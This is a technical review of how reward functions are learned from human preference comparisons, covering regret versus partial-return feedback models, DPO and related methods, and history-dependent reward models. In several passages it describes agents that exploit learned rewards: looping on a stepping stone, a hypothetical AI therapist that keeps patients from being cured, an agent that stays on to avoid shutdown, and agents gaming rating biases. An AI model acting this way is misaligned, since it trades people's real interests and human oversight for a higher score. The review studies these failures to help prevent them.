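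Some simulations do model missing information. Lang and Forré mention one from 2024 in which the overseer couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

Simulated evaluators also don't need time to watch trajectories. The pandemic experiment in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used 6,241 comparisons of full trajectories in each round of training. At one minute per comparison, a person would need 104 hours for each round.

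## What does a learner get wrong when it assumes the wrong feedback model?

A learner can arrive at a bad reward function even when evaluators are attentive, see everything that matters and answer as many questions as it asks. It may assume that evaluators add up rewards when they judge something else. Even if it knows exactly how they choose, their choices may not contain enough information to determine the best behaviour.

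### What unlimited comparisons leave open

To study how much information people's choices contain, Knox and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often. They call a feedback model identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that fits this data perfectly has the same best policies as the true combination. The partial return model is not identifiable in three situations.

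A learner can fail to identify the best action even when evaluators make no errors. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an equal chance of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5, and the agent should play safe. But an evaluator who judges by partial return prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing with either prize. Because the evaluator's choices are the same in both cases, the learner can't tell whether to gamble. The same problem arises when the evaluator judges by the change in expected return.

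Errors help here because their frequency depends on how far apart the options are. Under the logistic rule with β = 0.1, evaluators choose playing safe over losing 73% of the time. They choose winning over playing safe 75% of the time if the prize is 11 and 71% if it is 9. The learner can therefore work out whether the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. This relies on the logistic rule accurately describing people's errors.

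The same thing can happen when nothing in the task is random. Suppose a robot can leave a building by the stairs in one step, with a reward of −10, or by a ramp in two steps, with a reward of −4 for each. The ramp is better, but the stairs would be better if each step on the ramp had a reward of −6. An error-free evaluator who compares one-step segments prefers a step on the ramp in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such a task for any fixed segment length.

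Partial return also fails in tasks that can end after different numbers of steps, even if evaluators make errors. If we add 2 to all the courier's rewards, an ordinary move is worth +1 instead of −1, and the last move is worth +11 instead of +9. Every three-move segment gains 6, so comparisons between these segments stay the same. But the courier now earns 1 for each extra move, and without discounting it does best by never delivering the parcel. That is why partial return did so badly in the first round of the delivery game.

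Adding a constant to the reward for each move is harmless when the task has a fixed length, because every policy gains the same amount. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often fix the length of all their tasks. Another solution is to let some segments run past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. If the constant is 2, a segment with one real move and two empty steps gains 2, while a segment with three real moves gains 6, so the constant affects the choices between segments.

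The third failure concerns the discount factor, γ. In an earlier example, going right earned 10 immediately, while going left earned 4 and then 10, so left was better if γ was above 0.6. An evaluator who compares one-step segments by partial return picks right whatever γ is, because 10 is more than 4. These choices therefore contain no information about γ, although the best action depends on it.

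### Why regret avoids these failures

Knox and colleagues prove that regret is identifiable. A segment has zero regret, the minimum, exactly when each of its actions is optimal. If evaluators choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, any reward function that fits their choices must rank the zero-regret segments highest. Those segments contain all the optimal actions, so the reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one.

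In the gambling example, an evaluator who judges by regret prefers both the winning and the losing gamble to playing safe if the prize is 11, and prefers playing safe to both if it is 9. Adding 2 to the courier's rewards makes delivering the parcel a mistake, which changes the regrets. The discount factor affects regret even in one step. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 4 + 9 = 13 and going right is worth 10, so going right has a regret of 3. With γ = 0.5, going left is worth only 9, so it has a regret of 1.

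The proof makes the strong assumptions that the learner knows how the environment works, sees every possible pair of segments and can consider every reward function. It also assumes that the evaluators can tell the best actions from the others, so the learner can find the best policy largely because the evaluators already know it. Knox and colleagues compare this to learning from demonstrations, where algorithms often assume that the demonstrator acts almost optimally. The proof guarantees only that the learner finds the best policies, which Skalse and Abate consider too weak a standard.

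### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most learners assume partial return, but the evidence from the delivery game favours regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when a learner assumes partial return but people choose by regret. Their choices look like those of someone choosing by partial return with advantages as the rewards, so the learner recovers the advantages and uses them as rewards. For the courier, these are 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away.

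Treating advantages as rewards does no harm if the learner recovers the advantages exactly. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and no action has a higher one, so an agent earns the maximum possible total, 0, by always taking the best action. This holds for any discount factor, because accepting a loss now can't lead to a gain later.

Using the advantage as a reward can even speed up training. It is equivalent to adding the potential-based shaping reward that Ng, Harada and Russell described, with each state's true value as its potential. The agent can tell whether an action was a mistake without waiting for the consequences. Knox and colleagues found that agents in 100 small grid worlds learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, even when the advantages were estimated from 100,000 simulated preferences.

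Equal-length comparisons can't determine the zero point of these estimates. The learner might give the courier +1.5 for a move towards the goal and −0.5 for a move away. The gap is still 2, so the estimates fit the choices just as well. But a step away followed by a step back now earns 1, so an undiscounted agent that adds up these numbers will go back and forth forever, like the dog that never entered the house. An agent that picks the move with the highest number in each cell still walks straight to the goal.

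The zero point can also be wrong in the other direction. If the feedback over every loop has a negative total, an agent that sums it will end the task as soon as it can without losing more. This bias is useful for a courier, but not for a robot that should keep patrolling a building and stay away from the stairs.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using simulated evaluators who judged by regret. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that chose the action with the highest number in each state. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

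A designer could subtract the highest score in each state from every score in that state, so that the best action scores 0. This worked in the simulations, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the best policy if evaluators had actually judged by partial return. They prefer to include segments that run past the end of the task. In 30 grid worlds, this brought the highest scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

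"Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward" concludes that treating learned advantages as rewards is less harmful than it sounds, which may explain why methods based on partial return work well in practice. But the paper doesn't establish what determines whether the best loop has a positive or negative total, so a designer can't predict whether an agent will be biased towards looping or finishing. Advantages also depend on the environment. If a street closes, a courier's true rewards stay the same, but a move towards that street that used to be optimal may become a mistake, and its learned advantage will still be 0.

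### Mistaking a means for an end

The mistake is more dangerous when the learner treats the value of a state as its reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the difference with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She makes the same choice whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and eats them only for her health. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes it, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

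A learner is most likely to confuse reward with value when evaluators compare single moves from the same state. These moves differ only in where they lead, and an evaluator who looks ahead picks the move to the higher-value state. A learner that assumes partial return and gives each state a reward can match these choices only by using the values as rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, as long as the comparisons connect all the states. With longer segments, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

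They use an environment with three states to show how much harm this can do.

| State | True reward | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε |
| Stepping stone | −1 | Stay, or move to the goal |
| Goal | M, a large number | Return to the ordinary state |

The agent should maximise its average reward per step. Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal, so it earns 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

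Now suppose the learner gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 because evaluators like to see the agent there. Staying appears to earn 5 per step, while a full round appears to earn 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, so the agent stays on the stepping stone forever.

A much smaller error is enough to trap the agent. The stepping stone's value is about 97 higher than the ordinary state's, and the goal's is about 99 higher. With these numbers, a learned reward of 97% true reward and 3% value traps the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent gets trapped if M is large enough and ε is small enough. If the learned reward consists entirely of value and ε = 0.01, the agent gets trapped whenever M is above about 1.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so the agent gets trapped in nearly every case where the goal is worth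 pursuing.

When value is the reward, the agent receives reward again for every step it spends in a high-value state. Using the advantage as the reward would avoid this problem. The advantage compares each action with the best one available in the same state, so moving on from the stepping stone would score 0 and staying would score about −1.97.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can't visit the most rewarding states often, and it can repeatedly visit states that have a high value but a below-average reward. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

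Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually extend the time. If a learner treats each short success as an end in itself, the AI may keep repeating the one-minute exercise, because a cured patient would stop coming. Similarly, an agent that gets rewards for steps towards being shut down has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

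The therapist and the shutdown case are hypothetical, and the theorem about small errors applies only to the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. The ladder shows that an agent can get stuck this way in practice, but not how often.

### Which wrong assumptions are safe?

Bootstrapped return fits separate functions for reward and value. Marklund and Van Roy examined what happens when a learner assumes one of three feedback models and evaluators follow either that model or another of the three. The table shows whether the learner would arrive at a reward function that matches what the evaluators want with unlimited data. In the rows for regret, the learner knows how the environment works.

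| How evaluators choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The "yes" for partial return in the top row is compatible with the failures Knox and colleagues found, because Marklund and Van Roy allow segments of different lengths, with no upper limit.

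A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can fit partial return by setting V to zero, but a learner that assumes regret cannot. Suppose an agent is in a good place where staying gives a reward of -0.1 per step. Leaving gives a reward of 0 but leads to a bad place where every step gives -1. Evaluators who compare single steps by partial return prefer leaving to staying. A learner that assumes regret infers from this that leaving is the best action, so the agent moves to the bad place.

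If evaluators judge by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes partial return, what it learns depends on which pairs the evaluators see. Suppose action A has a reward of 0 and action B has a reward of 0.5, and either can lead to a promising state with a value of 1 or an unpromising one with a value of −1. If A leads to the promising state and B to the unpromising one, their bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, and evaluators choose A 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough in the dataset, the learner assigns A the higher reward. This can happen even if the evaluators estimate the state values correctly.

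However, bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs only if the beliefs affect choices through the segment's last state. An evaluator who judges by regret also uses beliefs to decide which action was best at each step. Suppose such an evaluator thinks the grid wraps around and approves of a robot that tries to move left at the left edge. The learner can fit this approval only by giving a high reward to the move itself, and the robot then keeps driving into the wall.

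*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes another possible mismatch, in which the learner and the evaluator keep track of different facts about the past. For example, a robot may know only the time of day, while its owner remembers whether the plant has had water. The learner then has to infer the evaluator's states as well as the rewards, which none of the three feedback models does.

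### Single replies from language models

Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that a chatbot trained on single replies produces the reply with the highest learned score whether the learner assumes partial return or regret. The score is interpreted as reward under partial return and as advantage under regret.

We can see the same thing in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers want the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model, so they subtract a penalty for the distance between the two, with a weight of α. If π* is the best model under this penalty and π_ref is the original one, then for a prompt x and a reply y

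α log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Q*(x, y) − V*(x)

The right-hand side is a form of advantage that accounts for the penalty. If the task ends after one reply, Q* is the reward for that reply. V* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt. The difference in advantage then equals the difference in reward, and DPO puts it into the logistic rule. For example, suppose evaluators prefer reply A to reply B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. If α = 1 and the original model was equally likely to write either reply, the trained model writes A about 7.4 times as often as B.

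The interpretation matters more in conversations with several turns. Knox and colleagues note that developers who assume partial return still train the chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, which effectively sets γ to 0. They find no good justification for this, since rewards in a long task should add up. But if the scores are advantages, they already include the effect on later turns, so maximising only the next reply's score is correct.

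Training a chatbot to maximise the sum of its replies' scores over a whole conversation could reward it for prolonging the conversation. If the scores are learned from comparisons of replies to the same prompt, the comparisons don't determine the zero point, so ordinary replies might all have positive scores. Each extra reply would then increase the total.

### Reasoning steps and agents

The choice of feedback model also matters when evaluators compare unfinished work. Suppose they prefer a coding agent that has written tests, because tests make the final program more likely to work. A learner that assumes this preference reflects partial return may treat writing tests as an end in itself, and the agent could keep adding tests instead of finishing the program.

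Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a training method based on regret, called RePO, for models that reason in several steps. Their definition of regret differs from Knox and colleagues'. It compares the best possible outcome from the current point with the outcome to expect if the model that wrote the step also writes the rest. In practice, a step's score is

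α × [ log(π / π_ref) + average of log(π / μ) over the later steps ]

where π is the model in training and μ is the model that wrote the text. The first term is DPO's score. The second lowers the score if the rest of the text is something that π would be less likely to write than μ. A simpler version leaves out μ, since many datasets don't record which model wrote the text or how likely it was to write it.

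Kim and colleagues trained two small language models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used about 16,000 synthetic comparisons for general requests and about 69,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions for math. The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, which learns from single replies labeled good or bad and doesn't use regret. Arena-Hard measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers, while GSM8K and MATH measure the percentage of math problems solved.

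| Model and test | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 1.7 billion, GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| 1.7 billion, MATH | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| 4 billion, Arena-Hard | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| 4 billion, GSM8K | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| 4 billion, MATH | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO on all six measures here, but KTO beat RePO on four of them. Modelling regret is therefore not the only way to improve on DPO.

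In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues cut off the ends of correct solutions and trained the models to prefer the complete versions. Adding 30,000 of these pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.6% to 77.7% under DPO but left it at about 80% under RePO. This suggests that RePO's score already favours solutions that reach an answer.

These results show that the score is useful for training, but not that people judge reasoning by regret, because the preferences in these experiments were synthetic or came from checking the final answer. The score could be useful however evaluators form their preferences.

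Assmus and colleagues train an agent directly from comparisons of segments, without a reward model. Their method, SP3O, uses the score they proposed for evaluators who extrapolate from what they watch. It collects several votes on each pair and inverts the logistic rule to estimate the gap between the two segments' scores, so a 73% share of the votes gives a gap of 1. It then makes the actions in the winning segment more likely and those in the losing segment less likely, in proportion to the gap.

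They prove that if the estimates of future reward are accurate, segments point towards the same improvements in the policy, on average, as whole trajectories. For inaccurate estimates, they derive a limit on the error in the estimated value of the policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

1/(1 − γ) × √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

where L is the segment length, N is the total number of steps evaluators watch, and ν is the largest possible error in their estimates of the future. Longer segments reduce the second term because the uncertain future is further away and discounted more. But they increase the first term because evaluators can compare fewer segments in the same time. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 lowers the second term from 0.96ν to 0.61ν and makes the first about 3.2 times as large.

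In simulations of a running robot, the best segment length increased with the number of steps evaluators could watch, as the formula predicts. Assmus and colleagues also compared SP3O on three robot tasks with three other methods that don't use a reward model. In the longest version of each task, SP3O did best with at least one of the three segment lengths they tried.

They then trained a language model to write less toxic text. SP3O learned from comparisons of single sentences, while DPO and another method, P3O, learned from comparisons of whole passages. With passages of up to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), SP3O did better than DPO and about as well as P3O. With limits of 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than it had at 64, while DPO and P3O reduced it more slowly.

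The evaluators in these tests had an easier job than people would. In the robot tasks, the simulated evaluators used the rewards the agent actually earned after each segment, and 50 of them voted on every pair. In the language task, a program scored each sentence for toxicity on its own, so it didn't have to predict how the passage would continue.

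## Can reward models be made flexible enough to fit how people judge?

If people take the past into account when they judge, or give some moments more weight than others, a designer can replace the plain sum of step rewards with a more flexible model. Each reward can depend on earlier steps, moments can have different weights, or a single score can cover the whole trajectory. The learner can also do without scores altogether.

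### Learning what to remember

Adding a fact about the past to the state can make the plant owner's preferences fit a reward function, but a designer has to know which fact to add. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, train a neural network to find it. They treat a trajectory as a bag of steps with one label, its total score. The network carries a hidden state h from step to step:

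hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁)

The function δ updates the memory and R scores the step. The network learns both functions by minimizing the squared error between its predicted totals and the labels. For the plant, h could count waterings, which would serve the same purpose as recording whether the soil is wet.

Early and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, using labels generated by a program. In one task, an agent had to fetch a key before a treasure zone gave any reward, but the state recorded only the agent's position. A memoryless model predicted the total rewards of new trajectories with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three models with memory. The best model overall also tolerated noisy labels. In the four navigation tasks, it outperformed the memoryless model with clean labels until at least 30% of its own labels were swapped, except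 on one measure.

These labels were much more informative than human feedback usually is, because each was an exact total and there were several thousand trajectories per task. Early and colleagues propose using human labels as a next step.

### Giving some moments more weight

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learn from comparisons and add a weight for each moment. The score of a segment is

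w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Each reward rₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step t. Each weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment, including later steps, and the weights add up to 1. The difference between two segments' scores is then the input to the logistic rule.

To see what the weights add, suppose a robot wipes a window. Each stroke starts and ends in the same position, and the state records only that position. A clean stroke is worth 5 and a clumsy one 0. An evaluator compares two segments and mostly remembers how each one ended.

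| Segment | Plain sum | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy, clean, clean | 10 | 4 |
| Clean, clean, clumsy | 10 | 2 |

Both segments contain the same strokes, so their unweighted sums are equal whatever reward each stroke gets, and the model predicts an even split. Discounting makes the fit worse because it reduces the weight of later strokes. With the weights in the table, the weighted sums differ by 2, and the model predicts the evaluator will choose the first segment 88% of the time.

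A reward with memory could fit the same choice without unequal weights, by penalising a clumsy stroke more when it follows clean ones. Which of the two the model learns affects the agent, because Kim and colleagues discard the weights after fitting and train the agent on the rewards alone. If the weights account for the choice, the agent gets 5 for a clean stroke at any time, but if the rewards account for it, the agent learns to take the order of the strokes into account. The training objective only measures how well the model predicts choices, so it doesn't determine which of these the model learns.

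The researchers themselves provided the human labels for the main experiments, making 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task. The table shows average scores over four tasks of each kind. For the mazes and locomotion, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The robot-arm scores are success rates in percent.

| Tasks | True reward | Memoryless reward | Memory, equal weights | Memory and learned weights |
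|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Memory alone helped only a little in the mazes and did slightly worse with the robot arm. However, the model with equal weights also used an older type of network, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test, a simulated one-legged robot learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. An agent with a memoryless reward failed to learn it, because the reward has to track how many times the robot has turned.

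An independent test gave a less favourable result. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics compared segments from many of the same tasks. With the training algorithm that Kim and colleagues had used, a memoryless reward averaged 51.7 on the same four mazes and the transformer averaged 51.1. The transformer's large advantage in the first study may therefore have depended on who gave the labels, how many labels there were, or how well the researchers had tuned the simpler model. With two other training algorithms, the transformer had the higher average in all three groups of tasks. The results came from only three training runs per task.

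*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) reports that a simpler method, which trains an agent from comparisons without a separate reward model, gets results competitive with those of transformer-based and history-dependent rewards. This makes it hard to treat the success of the flexible models as evidence about how people judge.

Researchers continue to use both approaches. *PrefMoE* (2026) builds on transformer models but criticizes them for still fitting a single reward model, as if all labels came from one coherent source. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nayak, Shaik and colleagues still score clips of a driving robot by a discounted sum of rewards, with γ = 0.9. Wang, who studied people correcting a robot arm, scores a stretch of movement by the average value of its moments, so length alone doesn't affect the score.

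### One score for the whole trajectory

Some methods ask for a single judgement at the end of each trajectory. In the simplest case, the score is still a sum of step rewards, but the learner sees only the total. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, recover the step rewards by least squares. If dₗ counts how often each kind of step occurs in trajectory l, and Gₗ is its score, they choose the rewards r that minimise

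Σ (dₗ · r − Gₗ)² + λ‖r‖²

where the last term discourages extreme values. Suppose a route with three ordinary moves and one market crossing scores −5, and a route with five ordinary moves and one crossing scores −7. Two extra moves cost 2, so a move is worth −1 and the crossing −2. If every route had the same mix of steps, the learner couldn't separate the two.

Efroni and colleagues prove upper bounds on the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with always acting optimally. If the agent knows how the environment works, the bound for their best algorithm grows as SAH√K, for S states, A actions, H steps per trajectory and K trajectories. That algorithm is too slow to run in practice. The bound for a practical one is larger by a factor of √(SA), which is 20 for 100 states and four actions. The results are theoretical and still assume that people judge a trajectory by adding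 up its rewards.

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, drop that assumption. The evaluator gives each trajectory τ a grade from 0 to K − 1, where K is now the number of grades. The model describes the trajectory by a list of features φ(τ) and gives each grade its own weights wᵢ:

P(grade = i) = exp(wᵢ · φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · φ(τ))

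The agent maximises the expected grade. If a trajectory has a 10% chance of a 0, a 20% chance of a 1 and a 70% chance of a 2, its expected grade is 1.6. A feature can describe the whole trajectory, such as "watered exactly once", so the model can fit the plant owner's judgments. But the designer has to supply the features, which again requires knowing what matters.

Elahi and colleagues prove that the average loss per trajectory shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. However, their margin of error grows exponentially with the size of the weights the model allows. In their grid-world simulations, they replaced it with a simpler margin proportional to 1/√n after n trajectories.

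### Doing without scores

None of these models can represent cyclic preferences, because each gives every trajectory or segment a number. Pooled preferences often form cycles, and a single evaluator's can too. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of someone who prefers whichever robot is better on two out of three features.

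| Robot | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Y | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Z | Worst | Middle | Best |

X beats Y on position and stability, Y beats Z on position and speed, and Z beats X on speed and stability.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a minimax winner, a random mixture of behaviours that no alternative beats more than half the time. Suppose evaluators choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. The minimax winner does A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. Against this mixture, each option wins half its comparisons. A reward model fitted to the same choices gives A the highest score, so an agent that maximises the score always does A, even though evaluators usually choose C over A.

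Swamy and colleagues look for such a mixture by letting an agent compete with its own recent behaviour. They reward each new trajectory according to its win rate against a stored set of 10 to 100 earlier ones. When they combined three simulated populations whose preferences formed a cycle, the method came very close to the exact minimax winner, while an agent with a reward model typically settled on a single option.

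They also tried a task that depends on history, in which the agent had to earn as much as possible in total while staying below a limit in the last quarter of the trajectory. An agent that kept to the limit in every quarter could earn at most four times the limit. The win-rate method consistently earned more than that, but the reward model often didn't. When the researchers randomly flipped some preferences, however, the win-rate method did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks, because it has no model to average out the noise. All the preferences in these experiments came from programs.

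Colaço Carr and colleagues adapt the idea to long tasks by comparing single steps instead of whole trajectories. A function M measures how strongly the evaluator prefers one step to another, and these preferences can be cyclic. One policy does at least as well as another if M is zero or more on average when we draw one step at random from each policy's long-run behaviour. The comparison therefore depends only on the share of time each policy spends on each kind of step. If the long run doesn't depend on the starting state, a memoryless policy that randomises can match the shares of any policy with memory, so the agent doesn't need memory. Computing the best policy takes polynomial time, as with ordinary rewards.

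Because of this simplification, the method can't express the plant owner's wishes. Suppose one robot flips a coin each day to decide whether to water in the morning or the evening, so it always waters once a day. Another flips a coin every morning and again every evening to decide whether to water then, so it waters twice on a quarter of days and not at all on another quarter. Both robots spend the same share of time on each kind of step, so they are equally good under every M.

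Colaço Carr and colleagues report that their method learned more efficiently than the win-rate method in 13 simulated tasks, where a program generated the preferences. Only two of the tasks involved preference cycles. In the other 11, the preferences came from an ordinary reward function.

For language models, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep a score and add a term for cycles. The log-odds that reply i beats reply j are

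r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ

The first part is the usual difference in reward. In the second, each reply has a list of numbers v, and the matrix W makes this part change sign when the replies swap places. With two numbers per reply, we can picture v as a hand on a clock. If three replies have equal rewards and point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, each can beat the next with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time.

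On artificial data that mixed cycles with a clear ranking, this model learned faster and more accurately than one with only the cyclic term. Allowing for cycles made little difference on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, where the gain for a small language model was 1.23%, but the benchmark may contain few cycles.

### What flexibility costs

A more flexible model can fit the same answers in more ways, so more data are needed to choose between them. Human data are scarce. *PrefMMT* (2024), a successor to the weighted transformer model, uses 100 comparisons per task and describes this as a realistic number to collect from people. The win-rate method needs 100,000 comparisons to train on 10,000 new trajectories if each is compared with a stored set of 10. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison for very short clips. Even at that speed, 100,000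 comparisons would take 83 to 139 hours. A trained preference model can make these comparisons instead of people, but the agent then inherits that model's errors.

Judging whole trajectories also makes it harder to assign credit to individual steps. Swamy and colleagues divide the win rate equally among all the steps. This doesn't change which policy is best, but a single mistake in a 100-step trajectory lowers the reward of all 100 steps by the same amount.

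If rewards depend on the past, the best policy may also need a memory. Early and colleagues give the agent the learned hidden state along with the reward. In their tests, agents that received the true rewards without the hidden information performed poorly. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether it has the key can't tell whether to look for it or go to the treasure. Elahi and colleagues nevertheless restrict their search to memoryless policies, because policies with memory often take too much computation in long tasks. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes the best history-dependent policy as its target.

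### Fitting a bias or correcting it

A model that fits people's judgements more closely also fits their mistakes. Early and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans holidays and learns from customers' star ratings. Suppose a customer's enjoyment over five days is 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 on one holiday and 3, 3, 3, 9, 9 on another. The first holiday has the higher total (30 against 27), but a customer who follows the peak-end rule will give the second more stars. An agent that maximises ratings will save money on the first three days and spend it on the last two.

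Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximise rewards with or without such a bias, and leave the question to others. They argue that the reward model must include the bias either way. A learner that ignores it would attribute the extra stars to whatever happened on the last day, such as a boat trip, and might then book boat trips for the first day too.

The argument for correcting the bias is that the customer lives through all five days, just as people in the longer cold-water trial felt all of its pain. An agent that optimises for the rating can also exploit the bias much more systematically than a travel agent would.

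But an apparent bias may reflect what the person wants. For example, a customer may enjoy the memory of a five-day holiday for years. *Subjective functions* (2025) points out that people who want outcomes to exceed their expectations will naturally prefer improvement, because their expectations keep rising as things get better. This explains the preference without treating it as an error, though it doesn't show that an agent should serve it. Preferences can also depend on what came before, and someone who wants a quiet evening after a bad day isn't making a mistake. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds a formal theory in which a person can value the same plan differently after a traumatic history than after an elating one.

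A designer who tries to correct a bias can also override a real preference. For example, a designer who assumed that every watering is worth the same would treat the plant owner's objection to a second watering as an error.

Better predictions can't show whether the hidden state describes something in the world, such as wet soil, or something in the evaluator's mind, such as a fading memory. As Early and colleagues note, the mathematics is the same in both cases.

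A designer can learn more by changing the presentation while keeping the behaviour fixed. If an evaluator's preference between two runs reverses when the same videos stop two seconds later, the preference may depend on where the video ends, or it may reflect what happened in those two seconds, so the designer should check that they contain nothing important. The reward model should not fit a preference that depends only on where the video is cut. If the owner objects to a second watering however the video is cut, the reward model should fit that objection. The holiday is a harder case because its ending is part of the trip itself. Whether the reward model should fit the customer's preference for the second trip depends on whether the customer would still choose it after seeing both the daily figures and the star rating.

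## Can people be helped to give feedback that fits the model?

A designer can try to get people to judge in the way the model assumes, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this: showing people the score that the learner assumes, training them to use it, and changing the question. They argue that this would be useful even with a perfect model of human judgement, because a different feedback model might need less data or computation.

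Most of their experiments used the delivery game from the 2022 study of partial return and regret. As in that study, participants learned the rewards before comparing short segments. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group they tried to steer towards a particular score. The table shows how often people's answers matched that score, for example by favouring the segment with the lower regret.

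| What the researchers did | Target score | People (steered, control) | Match in control group | Match in steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the score | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed the score | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people, same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
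| Trained people, new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed the question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changed the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Changed the question, game with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Every increase of more than five percentage points was statistically significant, and none of the other changes were.

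### Showing people the score

In the first experiment, one group saw each segment's partial return next to the animation. Another group saw the best score possible from the start, the best score still possible after the van's moves, and the difference between the two, which is the regret. The display labeled this difference "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use these numbers, and everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" Even so, each display led participants to agree with the score on the screen in about three-quarters of their answers.

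The answers also led to better reward functions. When the learner assumed the score that people had seen, it reached near-optimal driving more often with their answers than with the control group's at almost every training set size.

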